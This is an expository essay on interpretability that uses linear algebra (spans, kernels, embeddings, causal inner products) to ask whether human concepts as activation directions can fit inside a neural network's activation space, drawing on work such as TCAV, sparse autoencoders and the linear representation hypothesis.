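# Whether human concepts form a linear space that fits inside a neural network's activation space

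## The question and the linear algebra it needs

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons, each of which takes in numbers and outputs a single number. These numbers acquire their meaning during training rather than from a programmer, and interpretability researchers try to work out that meaning afterwards. Many of them assume that a concept such as "dog" or "irony" corresponds to a direction in the space of a layer's possible outputs. If every concept has a direction, we can ask how the resulting "concept space" relates to the space in which the network computes. The two might be the same, one might fit inside the other, or people might have more concepts than a network of a given size has room for.

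"Concept space" can mean three different things, and much of the disagreement comes from confusing them. The *concept span* is the set of all linear combinations of a network's concept directions, so it always lies inside the network's activation space. The *concept coordinate space* is an abstract space with one independent axis for each concept, and it can be defined whether or not any network could hold it. The *concept states* are the combinations of concepts that actually occur. They fill only part of the coordinate space, since no sentence involves every concept.

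*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information identifiable across different contexts, including units that people have no words for. Human concepts are the narrower set that people have, whether or not a particular network has them.

### Activation vectors, spans and maps

If a layer has only three neurons, a sentence might make them output 2, 5 and 3. The *activation vector* for that sentence is the list (2, 5, 3), which is also a point in the three-dimensional space R^3. The number of coordinates is the *ambient dimension*, d. Researchers look at the whole list because many single neurons have no clear meaning of their own (Bau, 2024, *Geometry of Distributed Representations*). In real language models d is in the thousands, but the algebra is the same.

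Suppose the concept "cycling" pushes the activation along (1, 1, 0) and "France" pushes it along (0, 1, 1). A *weighted sum* multiplies each vector by a number and adds the results. With a weight of 2 for cycling and 3 for France, the sum is 2 × (1, 1, 0) + 3 × (0, 1, 1) = (2, 5, 3), the activation above.

The *span* of some vectors is the set of all their weighted sums. Here it contains every point of the form (x, x + y, y), which is a plane through the origin. The point (2, 5, 3) lies on this plane, but (1, 0, 0) does not.

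A *basis* of a space is a list of vectors in the space such that each point of the space can be written as a weighted sum of them in exactly one way. The cycling and France vectors form a basis of the plane. Adding (1, 2, 1) to the list leaves the span unchanged, but the list is no longer a basis because (1, 2, 1) can now be written either as itself or as the sum of the cycling and France vectors. The *dimension* of a space is the number of vectors in a basis, which is the same for every basis. The plane has dimension 2 and R^3 has dimension 3.

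Let (1, 2, 1) stand for a third concept, the Tour de France, and write the three vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix A. The *rank* of a matrix is the dimension of the span of its columns. A has three columns but rank 2.

A matrix is also a *linear map*, a function that preserves addition and scaling. The matrix A maps a list of concept strengths, a point in the concept coordinate space, to an activation. It maps the strengths (2, 3, 0) to the activation (2, 5, 3), and doubling the strengths to (4, 6, 0) doubles the activation to (4, 10, 6).

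The *kernel* of a linear map is the set of inputs that it sends to zero. The strengths (1, 1, −1) are in the kernel of A because cycling plus France minus the Tour cancels out. A sentence about cycling and France, with strengths (1, 1, 0), therefore produces the same activation as a sentence about the Tour, with strengths (0, 0, 1), and later layers process both sentences identically. The rank of A and the dimension of its kernel add up to the number of columns. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) states the general result that with n concept directions in d dimensions, and n larger than d, the kernel has at least n − d dimensions. For five concepts in a three-neuron layer, the kernel has at least two dimensions.

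An *embedding* is a map that keeps distinct things distinct and preserves some stated structure. The map that sends (x, y) to (x, x + y, y) embeds the two-dimensional space of cycling and France strengths in R^3 and preserves addition and scaling. A linear map is an embedding exactly when its kernel contains only zero, so a four-dimensional space has no linear embedding in R^3. A map that only has to keep things distinct can pack two numbers into one by interleaving their digits, so that 0.25 and 0.71 become 0.2751, but this doesn't preserve sums or distances.

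An *isomorphism* is a reversible map that preserves structure in both directions. The same map from (x, y) to (x, x + y, y) is an isomorphism between R^2 and the plane it maps onto, but not between R^2 and all of R^3. Two finite-dimensional vector spaces are isomorphic exactly when their dimensions are equal, and one embeds linearly in the other exactly when its dimension is no larger. So if human concepts form a vector space, whether it fits inside a network's activation space depends only on the two spaces' dimensions.

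### A human space beside the machine space

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2018), by Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, introduced the picture of two spaces to interpretability. They described the state of a machine-learning model as a vector space, E_m, whose basis vectors correspond to data such as input features and neural activations. Humans, they wrote, work in a different vector space, E_h, spanned by implicit vectors that correspond to an unknown set of human-interpretable concepts. An interpretation of the model is then a function g from E_m to E_h, and when g is linear, they call it a linear interpretability. Of the three objects above, E_h is closest to the concept coordinate space. Kim and colleagues assumed this space as a framing and did not test whether human concepts add and scale as vectors do. Their method does not require this property, since it handles one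 concept at a time.

To study the concept of stripes, an analyst collects photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, then runs both sets through the network up to a chosen layer. A linear classifier learns to separate the two groups of activation vectors with a flat boundary. The *concept activation vector*, or CAV, is the vector at right angles to that boundary. If the classifier for a three-neuron layer learned the rule "striped when twice the first neuron minus the third exceeds 1", the CAV would be (2, 0, −1). *FastCAV* (2025), which presents a way to find these vectors with less computation, follows Kim and colleagues in treating poor separation as a sign that the network has not sufficiently learned the concept.

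Testing with CAVs (TCAV) then measures whether the network's answer depends on the concept. For each picture of a zebra, TCAV checks whether a small push of the activation along the "striped" vector would raise the network's score for "zebra". The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra pictures for which it would. Even a meaningless set of photographs yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the fit many times, typically 500, and keep only concepts whose scores differ significantly from 0.5. In two widely used image classifiers, they found that stripes were important for zebras and the colour red for fire engines, although neither concept was among the labels the networks had learned to predict. They also trained networks on pictures with captions of varying reliability, then used caption-free pictures to check whether each network relied on the image or the caption. The TCAV scores closely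 matched the results.

This is good evidence that particular human concepts leave usable traces in activation space. It is little evidence about whether the whole of E_h fits there, because g maps activations to readings in human terms. An embedding would have to go the other way, mapping each human concept state to a different activation.

If g were linear and reached every point of E_h, it would also yield a linear embedding of E_h in E_m. One could pick, for each basis vector of E_h, an activation that g sends to it, and extend that choice by weighted sums. In the cycling example, g reads off the first and third neurons of (2, 5, 3) and returns (2, 3), and the embedding sends (2, 3) back to (2, 5, 3). But Kim and colleagues wrote that g would "unavoidably not cover all possible human concepts". They presented this as a limit on interpretation in general and did not argue from dimensions,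 so it does not settle the embedding question.

### The linear representation hypothesis and the sparse autoencoder

The idea that directions carry meaning is older than TCAV. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found that in one language model's word vectors, "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman". Such regularities were patchy, according to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026). One set of word vectors that solved 75% of the analogies in some tests solved fewer than 30% in a larger one. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) turned the idea into a general claim about neural networks. Lee and colleagues counted two new papers that used the term "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

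Under the hypothesis, activations are weighted sums of concept directions. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, write this as f = Az, where f is the activation, z lists the strengths of m concepts, and the columns of A are the vectors that the concepts add. The matrix in the cycling example is a small instance of A. In a stronger form of the hypothesis, each strength can also be read off linearly with an *inner product*, which multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. When only cycling and France are present, the inner product of (2, 5, 3) with (1, 0, 0) is 2, the strength of cycling. The vector that reads a concept, here (1, 0, 0), can differ from the vector that adds it, here (1, 1, 0).

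Researchers rarely know A or z in advance. They usually estimate both with a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that learns to reconstruct activations. Its first half turns an activation vector into a much longer list of strengths, nearly all zero. Its second half rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of learned vectors, one for each strength. These vectors are called the *dictionary*. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total strength used, which pushes the autoencoder to rebuild each activation from few vectors.

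In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet, with dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million vectors. On average, fewer than 300 vectors were active for any one token (a word or piece of a word). Many vectors had a recognisable subject, such as one that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. These dictionaries are rough inventories of what the layer holds. The activations rebuilt from them captured at least 65% of the variance, which may leave a good deal out, and about 65% of the vectors in the largest dictionary were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

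### The counting argument and the case in favour

There is a short argument that human concepts cannot fit inside a network. The version below is reconstructed from parts that appear separately in the literature and is not any named author's view.

1. Each human concept has a direction in activation space.
2. Concept space is the span of these directions.
3. There are more human concepts than activation space has dimensions.
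4. So concept space has more dimensions than activation space.
5. So concept space cannot be embedded in activation space.

Premise 3 looks the safest. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) treat it as obvious that concepts far outnumber the few thousand dimensions of a typical embedding. In a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah described a dictionary of 13 million vectors that had entries for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, yet the model could also answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections there. He inferred that the model had at least a hundred times more features than the dictionary, and probably more than that. This estimates the number of features in one network, not the number of human concepts, though people do have concepts of particular coffee shops.

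Published work treats the mismatch as something to explain, not as a refutation. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) explains that so many concepts can coexist as distinct directions in so few dimensions because the directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues rejected the idea that a linear representation can store only as many features as it has dimensions. In the argument itself, step 5 follows from step 4 if the embedding must be linear, but step 4 does not follow from the premises, because vectors in R^d never span more than d dimensions.

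The case in favour starts from what researchers can do with directions. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) distinguishes three senses in which concepts behave linearly: simple probes can read them, pushing an activation along a direction changes the output, and activations are additive mixtures of directions. Each has some support:

- **Reading.** Lee and colleagues describe a network trained on records of the board game Othello. A linear probe could tell "my stone" from "your stone" with 99% accuracy at its fourth layer, but managed only 62–75% for "white" and "black". The success depended on choosing the concept that the network had organised its activations around.
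- **Changing.** When Templeton and colleagues turned up the Golden Gate Bridge vector, the model's text drifted towards the bridge.
- **Adding.** The word arithmetic of 2013 is the classic example. Olah takes addition, together with the scaling of a vector to match a concept's intensity, to be the core of what "linear" should mean.

In addition, few concepts are active in any one input. Peng and colleagues give the example of a headline about Djokovic beating Nadal at Wimbledon, which involves tennis, two players, a final, England and a decisive win, but almost no other concepts. The kernel does harm only when two states that actually occur produce the same activation. The cycling matrix has a kernel, but if at most one of its three concepts were ever active, the activations would lie along three different directions and no two states would produce the same one. So the concept states that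 occur might embed even when the full coordinate space does not.

The counting argument needs premise 1, that every human concept has a direction. The case in favour needs it too if its conclusion is to cover all human concepts and not just those researchers have probed. The evidence is narrower than the premise because the experiments test selected concepts in selected models. Lee and colleagues point out that a linear representation of one concept does not justify the claim that another has one. Barez and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is a useful approximation in some settings, but that there is substantial evidence against it as a universal law.

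The table lists the sections that test each claim. The last section, *What the arguments and evidence support*, weighs the results together.

| Claim | Where it comes under test |
|---|---|
| 1. Each human concept has a direction | *What a concept direction is*; *Whether a network has one definite set of concept directions*; *Concepts that take up more than one direction*; *Whether people and networks have the same concepts* |
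| 2. Concept space is the span of the directions | *Whether human concepts can be added and scaled like vectors* |
| 3. Concepts outnumber dimensions | *How many dimensions human concepts need* |
| 4. Concept space has more dimensions than activation space | *What the span of concept directions is and how large it can be* |
| 5. No embedding exists | *How a network can store more concepts than it has dimensions*; *How many dimensions human concepts need* |
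| In favour: concepts can be read and changed linearly | *What a concept direction is* |
| In favour: concepts combine by addition | *Whether human concepts can be added and scaled like vectors* |
| In favour: few concepts are active at once | *How a network can store more concepts than it has dimensions* |

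## What a concept direction is

The first premise of the counting argument is that every human concept has a direction in activation space. Researchers use "direction" for at least three things, as Veitch (2023) pointed out in *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?* One is a constant difference between matched words, as in the word arithmetic of 2013 with "king" and "queen". Another is a linear probe, a set of weights that predicts from the activation whether, say, the next word will be English or French. A third is a steering vector, which changes one attribute of the output when added to the activation and leaves other attributes alone. Nothing obvious guarantees that a direction of one kind is also a direction of the other kinds. For example, a probe might detect a concept that the network never uses, in which case pushing the activation along the probe's weights could have no useful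 effect.

### Matched words at the last layer

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) makes the first sense precise and derives the other two from it. It defines a concept as any factor that can change in isolation, as when a text switches from English to French and keeps its meaning. It considers only concepts with two values and defines each by its *counterfactual pairs*, which are pairs of words that differ only in that concept. For example, male⇒female is the collection of pairs such as (man, woman) and (king, queen). Two concepts are *causally separable* if each can vary independently of the other. Language and sex are separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist, but English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not, because one word cannot switch to both languages.

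Their theory concerns the last layer of a language model. There the model has an activation vector for the text so far and one fixed vector for each word in its vocabulary. A word's score is the inner product of the two, and its probability is proportional to e raised to that score. The logarithm of the odds of "queen" against "king" is therefore the difference between their scores, which equals

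activation · (queen vector − king vector).

If the differences for all the male–female pairs point the same way, their common vector is a linear probe. Its inner product with the activation gives the log-odds of the female word, up to a positive factor that depends on the pair. Park and colleagues regard this as an ideal probe. If the French texts in a collection were mostly about men, a classifier trained on the collection could learn to treat French as a sign of maleness, but the difference between "queen" and "king" contains no information about that correlation.

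"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" tested 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA-2, including verb forms, plurals, countries and capitals, and pairs of languages. For each word pair, the paper estimated the concept's direction from the other pairs, then checked how well the held-out pair lined up with it. The held-out pairs lined up much better than random pairs of words for every concept except the relation between a thing and its part. The French⇒Spanish vector also separated French from Spanish passages of Wikipedia, while the male⇒female vector did not.

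A steering vector is a direction in the space of activations, not the space of word vectors. Park and colleagues define it using pairs of texts, such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England", that change the odds of one concept but not of any concept separable from it. They proved that a concept's steering vector has a positive inner product with that concept's probe vector and a zero inner product with the probe vector of every separable concept. Adding the male-to-female steering vector to an activation therefore raises the odds of "queen" over "king" without changing the odds of "roi" over "king".

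### Adding a concept and reading it

The same requirement appears in the work of Garg and colleagues, who do not tie concepts to word pairs or to the last layer. In their terms, the vector that a concept adds to the activation is its *representation vector*, and the vector that reads its strength is its *probe vector*. They illustrate the difference with the concepts "cat" and "happy". Suppose a layer has two neurons, and let the representation vectors be (1, 0) for cat and (1, 1) for happy. These vectors are 45 degrees apart. A text with cat at strength 2 and happy at strength 3 produces the activation

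2 × (1, 0) + 3 × (1, 1) = (5, 3).

Reading cat with its own representation vector gives 5 instead of 2, because happy adds 3 to the reading. The probe vector (1, −1) gives the correct value, 5 − 3 = 2, and the probe vector (0, 1) gives 3 for happy. Both readings are exact at any strengths because each probe vector is at right angles to the other concept's representation vector. The two representation vectors don't have to be at right angles to each other.

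Garg and colleagues proved in their Proposition 9 how far the two kinds of vector can diverge. A concept's probe vector can be nearly at right angles to its own representation vector, even while all the representation vectors in the layer point almost the same way and all the probe vectors do too. Their construction adds one large shared vector to every representation vector and a different one to every probe vector. A small version needs four neurons:

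| Concept | Representation vector | Probe vector |
|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0, 3, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 3) |
| Second | (0, 1, 3, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 3) |

Each probe vector has an inner product of 1 with its own concept's representation vector and 0 with the other's, so both concepts can be read without error. But the angle between each concept's probe and representation vectors is about 84 degrees, while the angle between the two representation vectors is only about 26 degrees. Someone who measured these angles without knowing which vector was which would probably conclude that the two concepts were closely related and that neither had much to do with its own probe.

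The trick needs long vectors, because an inner product is the product of the two lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. If a concept's two vectors have an inner product of about 1, the cosine can be small only if the lengths are large. By Proposition 11, if no vector is longer than γ and the reading error stays below ε, the cosine is at least (1 − ε)/γ². In the table, every vector has length √10 and the cosine is 0.1, the smallest value the bound allows. When all vectors have length 1 and the error shrinks to zero, a concept's two vectors coincide and the vectors for different concepts end up at right angles. The familiar picture of one direction per concept therefore depends on a limit on vector length as well as on linearity.

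Each dictionary entry in a sparse autoencoder has two weight vectors, one in the encoder and one in the decoder, and people have wondered which is the concept's true direction. Garg and colleagues answer that a concept has both a representation vector and a probe vector.

### The inner product that joins them

Converting between probe vectors and representation vectors requires an extra choice. Suppose we double the first neuron's activation and halve every weight applied to it. The network's outputs don't change, but the representation vectors for cat and happy become (2, 0) and (2, 1), which are 27 degrees apart instead of 45, and the cat probe becomes (½, −1). Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, conclude that probe vectors and representation vectors are different kinds of object stored in the same format. They proved that no rule for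 converting probe vectors into representation vectors works under every such change of coordinates, unless it sends every vector to zero. Choosing an inner product provides a rule but restricts which changes of coordinates are allowed. Researchers who add probe weights to activations as steering vectors have made this choice, often without stating it.

Park and colleagues propose choosing the inner product so that causally separable concepts come out at right angles, and call the result a *causal inner product*. In the two-neuron example, the following product does the job:

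⟨u, v⟩ = 2u₁v₁ + u₁v₂ + u₂v₁ + u₂v₂.

Under this inner product, the product of the cat probe (1, −1) and the happy probe (0, 1) is 0. The product of the cat probe and any vector v is v₁, which is the ordinary inner product of v with (1, 0). The cat probe is thus converted into the cat representation vector (1, 0), and the happy probe is converted into (1, 1) in the same way. Park and colleagues proved that this works in general, as long as each concept is separable from enough other concepts for their vectors to form a basis of the space. Under that condition, the constant difference, the probe and the steering vector are three representations of the same object.

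To find such a product in a real model, they assumed that knowing whether a randomly chosen word is French reveals little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. More than one product fits this assumption, so they chose a convenient one that they could compute from the spread of the word vectors. They used it to turn the male⇒female word difference into a steering vector, which they added to the activation for "Long live the". As they increased the strength, "queen" overtook "king" as the most likely next word, and "king" eventually dropped out of the top five. In a similar test, the odds of "queen" over "king" rose, but the odds of "King" over "king" did not.

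How much this supports premise 1 depends on the layer. The derivation uses the formula for choosing the next word, so it holds only at the last layer, as Lee and colleagues stress. Experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in earlier layers. In one 28-layer model, probes and steering vectors for traits such as sycophancy and truthfulness worked best at layer 15. Lee and colleagues also show that, at any layer, adding a multiple of a vector to an activation raises that vector's reading in proportion. But this is true of any vector, including a random one, so it isn't evidence that the rest of the network responds to the change.

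### Concepts without an opposite

Matched pairs cover only some human concepts. *Truthfulness* does not correspond to any particular pair of words, according to *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025), and a single pair can fit several concepts. "King" and "queen" differ in both sex and first letter. "Animal" has no natural opposite to pair it with.

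Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the definition to concepts such as "animal". They start from the set of words that have an attribute, so "dog" and "cats" belong to the set for mammal and to the larger set for animal. Adding the animal direction to the activation must raise the probability of an animal word. It must also leave the odds of a mammal against a bird unchanged, since otherwise the direction would partly represent "mammal". They proved from these conditions that, in the coordinates of the causal inner product and with a suitable zero point, the animal direction has the same positive inner product with every animal word and a zero inner product with every other word. The size of that positive inner product determines a length for the concept, so "animal" is a vector with a magnitude as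 well as a direction.

Concept vectors can be combined because they have lengths. Park and colleagues represent a category with several values, such as {mammal, bird, fish}, as the *polytope* whose corners are the vectors of those values. A polytope is a flat-sided shape, like a triangle or a pyramid, in any number of dimensions. Hierarchy appears as right angles, so the vector from "animal" to "mammal" is at right angles to the vector for "animal". They estimated vectors for more than 900 nested concepts from WordNet, a database of English word meanings, in the Gemma and LLaMA-3 language models, and reported that the geometry matched the hierarchy.

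Critics replied that almost any set of words would have produced the same geometry. Random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles to one another, with a typical cosine of about 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions, or 0.02 when d is 2,048. The causal inner product makes this more likely because it involves *whitening*, which spreads the word vectors evenly in all directions. Polytopes are also easy to produce, since any three points that don't lie on a line form a triangle, and any four that don't lie in a plane form a pyramid. The critics' tests found right angles and polytopes for categories of unrelated words, and for random, untrained word vectors as well. They also found "joy" at right angles to "sadness", though the two are opposites.

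A six-word example shows why the hierarchy result is vulnerable too. Suppose whitening has put the vectors for "table", "rain", "seven", "piano", "salt" and "Tuesday" at right angles, each with length 1. We can group the first three into a meaningless category, "glim", and represent it by their average, (⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0, 0, 0). The vector from "glim" to "table" is (⅔, −⅓, −⅓, 0, 0, 0), and its inner product with the glim vector is 2/9 − 1/9 − 1/9 = 0. Glim and table therefore satisfy the same relation as animal and mammal. A real model has many more words than dimensions, so a made-up hierarchy would satisfy the relation only approximately.

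According to Lee and colleagues, Park and colleagues stressed in response that the cosine between "animal" and the step from "animal" to "mammal" is close to zero, but not when a random vector replaces "animal". Lee and colleagues consider this contrast largely trivial. A random vector is nearly at right angles to "mammal", so the step from the random vector to "mammal" points partly backwards along the random vector, and the cosine cannot be zero. The test can tell nested word lists from unrelated ones, but the glims would pass it. Yao and colleagues see some progress in the exchange, because stating an inner product at least turns the disagreement into a definite question about which inner product supports the claim.

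A separate line of theory predicts that training produces such shapes. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) traces this theory to work on classification networks, in which the categories at the last layer converge to the corners of a *simplex*, the simplest kind of polytope. The theory gives a reason to expect polytopes in trained networks, but finding one still isn't informative, because random vectors form them too. This objection mostly doesn't affect the earlier result on matched pairs, because real pairs did better than random ones in that test. Premise 1 doesn't depend on the right angles or polytopes, since it needs only a vector for each concept.

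### Directions fitted from examples

Most concept vectors come from a classifier trained on examples, like the concept activation vectors that Kim and colleagues introduced. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) examined how stable these vectors are in image-recognition networks and found three problems.

Nicolson and colleagues argue that concept vectors found at different layers are generally inconsistent. Two such vectors would be consistent if adding the first at the earlier layer always had the same effect as adding the second at the later one. This fails, for example, when the step between the layers replaces negative numbers with zero. Adding 1 to an activation of 2 then raises the next layer's value by 1, but adding 1 to an activation of −3 changes nothing. No single vector at the later layer can match both cases, so "the stripes direction" has a definite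 meaning only when the layer is specified.

A fitted vector can also mix concepts. If the striped pictures in a training set also tend to be red, the vector labelled "striped" may respond to red as well. In a case study on diagnosing melanoma, a skin cancer, this mixing made the explanations uninterpretable, and the choice of pictures to serve as examples *without* the concept substantially changed what a vector meant. Nicolson and colleagues used artificial images in which they controlled the colour, shape, texture and place of every object, and obtained vectors that stood for stripes on one side of the picture rather than stripes in general. These results don't show that networks lack concept directions, but they do show that the label on a fitted vector may describe the examples used to fit it better than it describes the vector.

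In *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) allow a concept to occupy a subspace of several dimensions and test that subspace with four measures. *Retention* is how well a probe can read the concept inside the subspace, and *leakage* is how well a probe can still read it after the subspace is removed. *Purity* is how poorly a probe reads another concept inside the subspace, and *interference* is how much removing the subspace damages that other concept. Most earlier work measured only one or two of these.

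In BERT's representations of short biographies labelled with 28 professions and two genders, an ordinary linear classifier and an erasure method called LEACE both found a gender subspace with the best possible retention. But removing the classifier's subspace left much of the gender information readable, while removing LEACE's left almost none. Gender could therefore be read from more than one subspace, and the classifier had not found all of them.

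The four-neuron table above shows one way this can happen. Deleting the part of the activation that lies along the first concept's probe vector changes that concept's representation vector from (1, 0, 3, 0) to (0.9, 0, 3, −0.3). The first neuron still carries 90% of its original signal for the first concept and still doesn't respond to the second. So a probe vector that reads a concept perfectly can be a poor guide to how the network represents it.

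Naowarat and colleagues also studied the speech model HuBERT. Speech sounds fitted well into a compact subspace, but speaker identity did not. A subspace fitted to 40 speakers worked poorly on 40 new ones, and fitting it to 1,172 speakers helped only a little. Allowing up to 700 dimensions helped further, but the subspace then also captured information about speech sounds. A person's voice is clearly a human concept, and a single direction seems to be a poor description of how HuBERT represents voices in general. *Concepts that take up more than one direction* discusses a related problem with circles and curves.

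### What premise 1 may assume

Lee and colleagues propose that any claim of linear representation should name the model, the layer, the concept and the set of inputs, and should state whether the concept can be read or whether the network uses it. A concept is readable if some linear function of the activation predicts it with an average error below a stated tolerance. The network uses the concept if changing its representation in a specified way produces the matching change in the output. A readable concept is not necessarily one the network uses.

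Premise 1 is a claim about a model and a layer. It requires a representation vector for each concept, because activations are sums of these vectors. A successful probe doesn't provide them. In the four-neuron example, the activations lie in the plane spanned by the two representation vectors, but not in the plane spanned by the two probe vectors. The concept span should therefore be the span of the representation vectors. Premise 1 doesn't need to assume that these vectors are at right angles, that they match the probe vectors, or that they carry over from one layer to the next.

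The word "each" is harder to defend. The part–whole relation failed in the tests on LLaMA-2. Merullo and colleagues, whose work Lee and colleagues describe, found that a linear map inside a language model could take a country to its capital but could not take a company to its chief executive. Pairs like a company and its chief executive appear together less often in the training text, and earlier work had found that models can know such facts well even when no linear map captures them. Premise 1 is reasonable for concepts that researchers have located and tested by intervention in a given layer, but it remains an assumption for all human concepts at once.

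## What the span of concept directions is and how large it can be

Suppose that premise 1 is true and that some layer has a representation vector for every human concept. There are more of these vectors than the layer has dimensions, but this does not imply step 4, that their span has more dimensions than activation space. The number of vectors equals the dimension of their span only if the vectors are *linearly independent*, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others.

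No list of more than d vectors in R^d is linearly independent. For example, among any four vectors in a three-neuron layer, at least one is a weighted sum of the others. If the first three are independent, they form a basis of R^3, so the fourth is a weighted sum of them. If they aren't, one of the three is a weighted sum of the other two. The span has at most three dimensions, however many vectors are added. So if premises 1 and 2 are true, step 4 is false.

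*Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026), a paper on reading and steering models that process both images and text, points out that the fixed word vectors at a language model's last layer can serve as a ready-made, labelled dictionary of concept directions. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 has 32,000 of these vectors in 4,096 dimensions, so at least 27,904 of them are weighted sums of the rest. The model uses these vectors to read activations, not to add to them, so their span is not the concept span, but the span of any list of vectors in R^d has at most d dimensions. The same limit applies when a concept occupies a subspace of several dimensions, as in the framework of Naowarat and colleagues, because the sum of many subspaces of R^d is still a subspace of R^d.

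The concept span may well be all of activation space. Any d linearly independent representation vectors span that space, and d vectors with no special alignment are almost always independent. Concept space, in the sense of premise 2, would then equal activation space. But d random vectors would have the same span, so we would learn very little about the concepts from this equality. The span also contains points that match no thought anyone has had, such as 3 times "irony" minus 40 times "cycling".

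### The concept coordinate space

Step 4 becomes true if "concept space" means the concept coordinate space, R^m for m concepts. Step 5 then follows as well. In the notation of Garg and colleagues, the activation is Az, and the m columns of A are vectors in R^d. If m exceeds d, they aren't independent, so there is a list of weights k, not all zero, for which Ak = 0. Then, for every z,

A(z + k) = Az + Ak = Az.

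The lists z and z + k differ but produce the same activation, so A isn't an embedding. Every linear map from R^m to R^d is a matrix of this shape, so no linear map embeds R^m in R^d.

The rank of A is at most d, so the kernel has at least m − d dimensions. With a million concepts and 4,096 neurons, that is at least 995,904 dimensions. Any two lists that produce the same activation differ by a member of the kernel, as the lists for the two texts about cycling in France and the Tour de France did.

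This merging matters for steering, where researchers often make a steering vector by subtracting the activation for one text from the activation for another that expresses the concept. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* argues that this difference cannot predict how a given prompt will respond to steering, because many different changes in concept strengths can produce the same difference. In a test on a small Gemma model, prompts with similar difference vectors were no more alike than other prompts in how strongly they had to be steered before the concept appeared in the output (the correlation was −0.034). The result fits the kernel argument, though steering could be unpredictable for other reasons, such as the non-linear steps in later layers.

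A theorem that L. E. J. Brouwer published in 1912 implies that no continuous map from the coordinate space R^m to R^d, curved or not, is one-to-one when m exceeds d. This holds even if each strength stays between 0 and 0.01. As long as all m strengths can vary independently, the map must send some different lists of strengths to the same point. Interleaving the digits of two numbers avoids this limit only because it is discontinuous, so a tiny change in one number can make the result jump.

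### What remains when the kernel collapses

R^m doesn't fit, but a simplified version of it, called a *quotient space*, does. Each point of the quotient space is a group of all the lists of strengths that differ from one another by a member of the kernel. All the lists in a group produce the same activation, and different groups produce different activations, so the quotient space is isomorphic to the concept span. In the cycling example, the groups are the lines in R^3 parallel to the kernel vector (1, 1, −1), and each line corresponds to one point of the plane of activations.

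The quotient space keeps every difference that shows up in the activation, but it can lose the strengths of individual concepts. The strengths of cycling, France and the Tour all vary along each of the parallel lines, so a group has no definite value for any of them. A fourth concept, irony, with representation vector (0, 0, 1) outside the plane, would have a definite value in each group, because every kernel vector has a zero in the place for irony. The activation's inner product with the probe vector (1, −1, 1) equals irony's strength, since the probe's inner product with the irony vector is 1 and with each of the other three is 0.

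A concept's strength can be recovered from the activation exactly when its representation vector is not a weighted sum of the others. If there are more concepts than activation dimensions (m > d) and every concept adds something to the activation, at most d − 1 concepts meet this condition. If the vectors also have no special alignment, none do, because any d of them span the space.

### Three concepts in a plane

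A layer with two neurons and three concepts illustrates the merging. Suppose the concepts have representation vectors of length 1 at 120 degrees to one another: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), where 0.87 is √3/2 rounded. If each concept is either absent or present at strength 1, there are eight combinations.

| Concepts present | Activation |
|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) |
| First | (1, 0) |
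| Second | (−0.5, 0.87) |
| Third | (−0.5, −0.87) |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) |
| First and third | (0.5, −0.87) |
| Second and third | (−1, 0) |
| All three | (0, 0) |

The eight combinations produce only seven activations, at the six corners and the centre of a regular hexagon. The three vectors sum to zero, so the kernel consists of the multiples of (1, 1, 1), and a text with all three concepts produces the same activation as a text with none.

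Allowing negative strengths causes more collisions. Suppose the first concept is "warm" and a strength of −1 means "cold". A cold text then produces the activation (−1, 0), which is also the activation for the second and third concepts together.

### The concept states

The concept states embed as long as no two of them differ by a member of the kernel, however large the kernel is. In the plane, ruling out negative strengths and texts with all three concepts is enough. The three vectors divide the plane into three wedges, and each point inside a wedge is a sum of positive multiples of the two vectors at its edges, in exactly one way. Every point in the plane therefore comes from exactly one state, even though the strengths can take any positive value and R^3 as a whole cannot be embedded in the plane. Peng and colleagues include both kinds of restriction in their version of the linear representation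 hypothesis: strengths are never negative, and at most K concepts are active at once. A paper in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes interpretability research, also explains that sparsity makes it possible to recover which combination of concepts produced an activation.

The concept states do not form a vector space. In the plane, the first and second concepts together are a state, and so is the third alone, but the sum of these two states is not. So dimension alone doesn't readily settle whether the states embed, and the answer depends heavily on what the embedding has to preserve.

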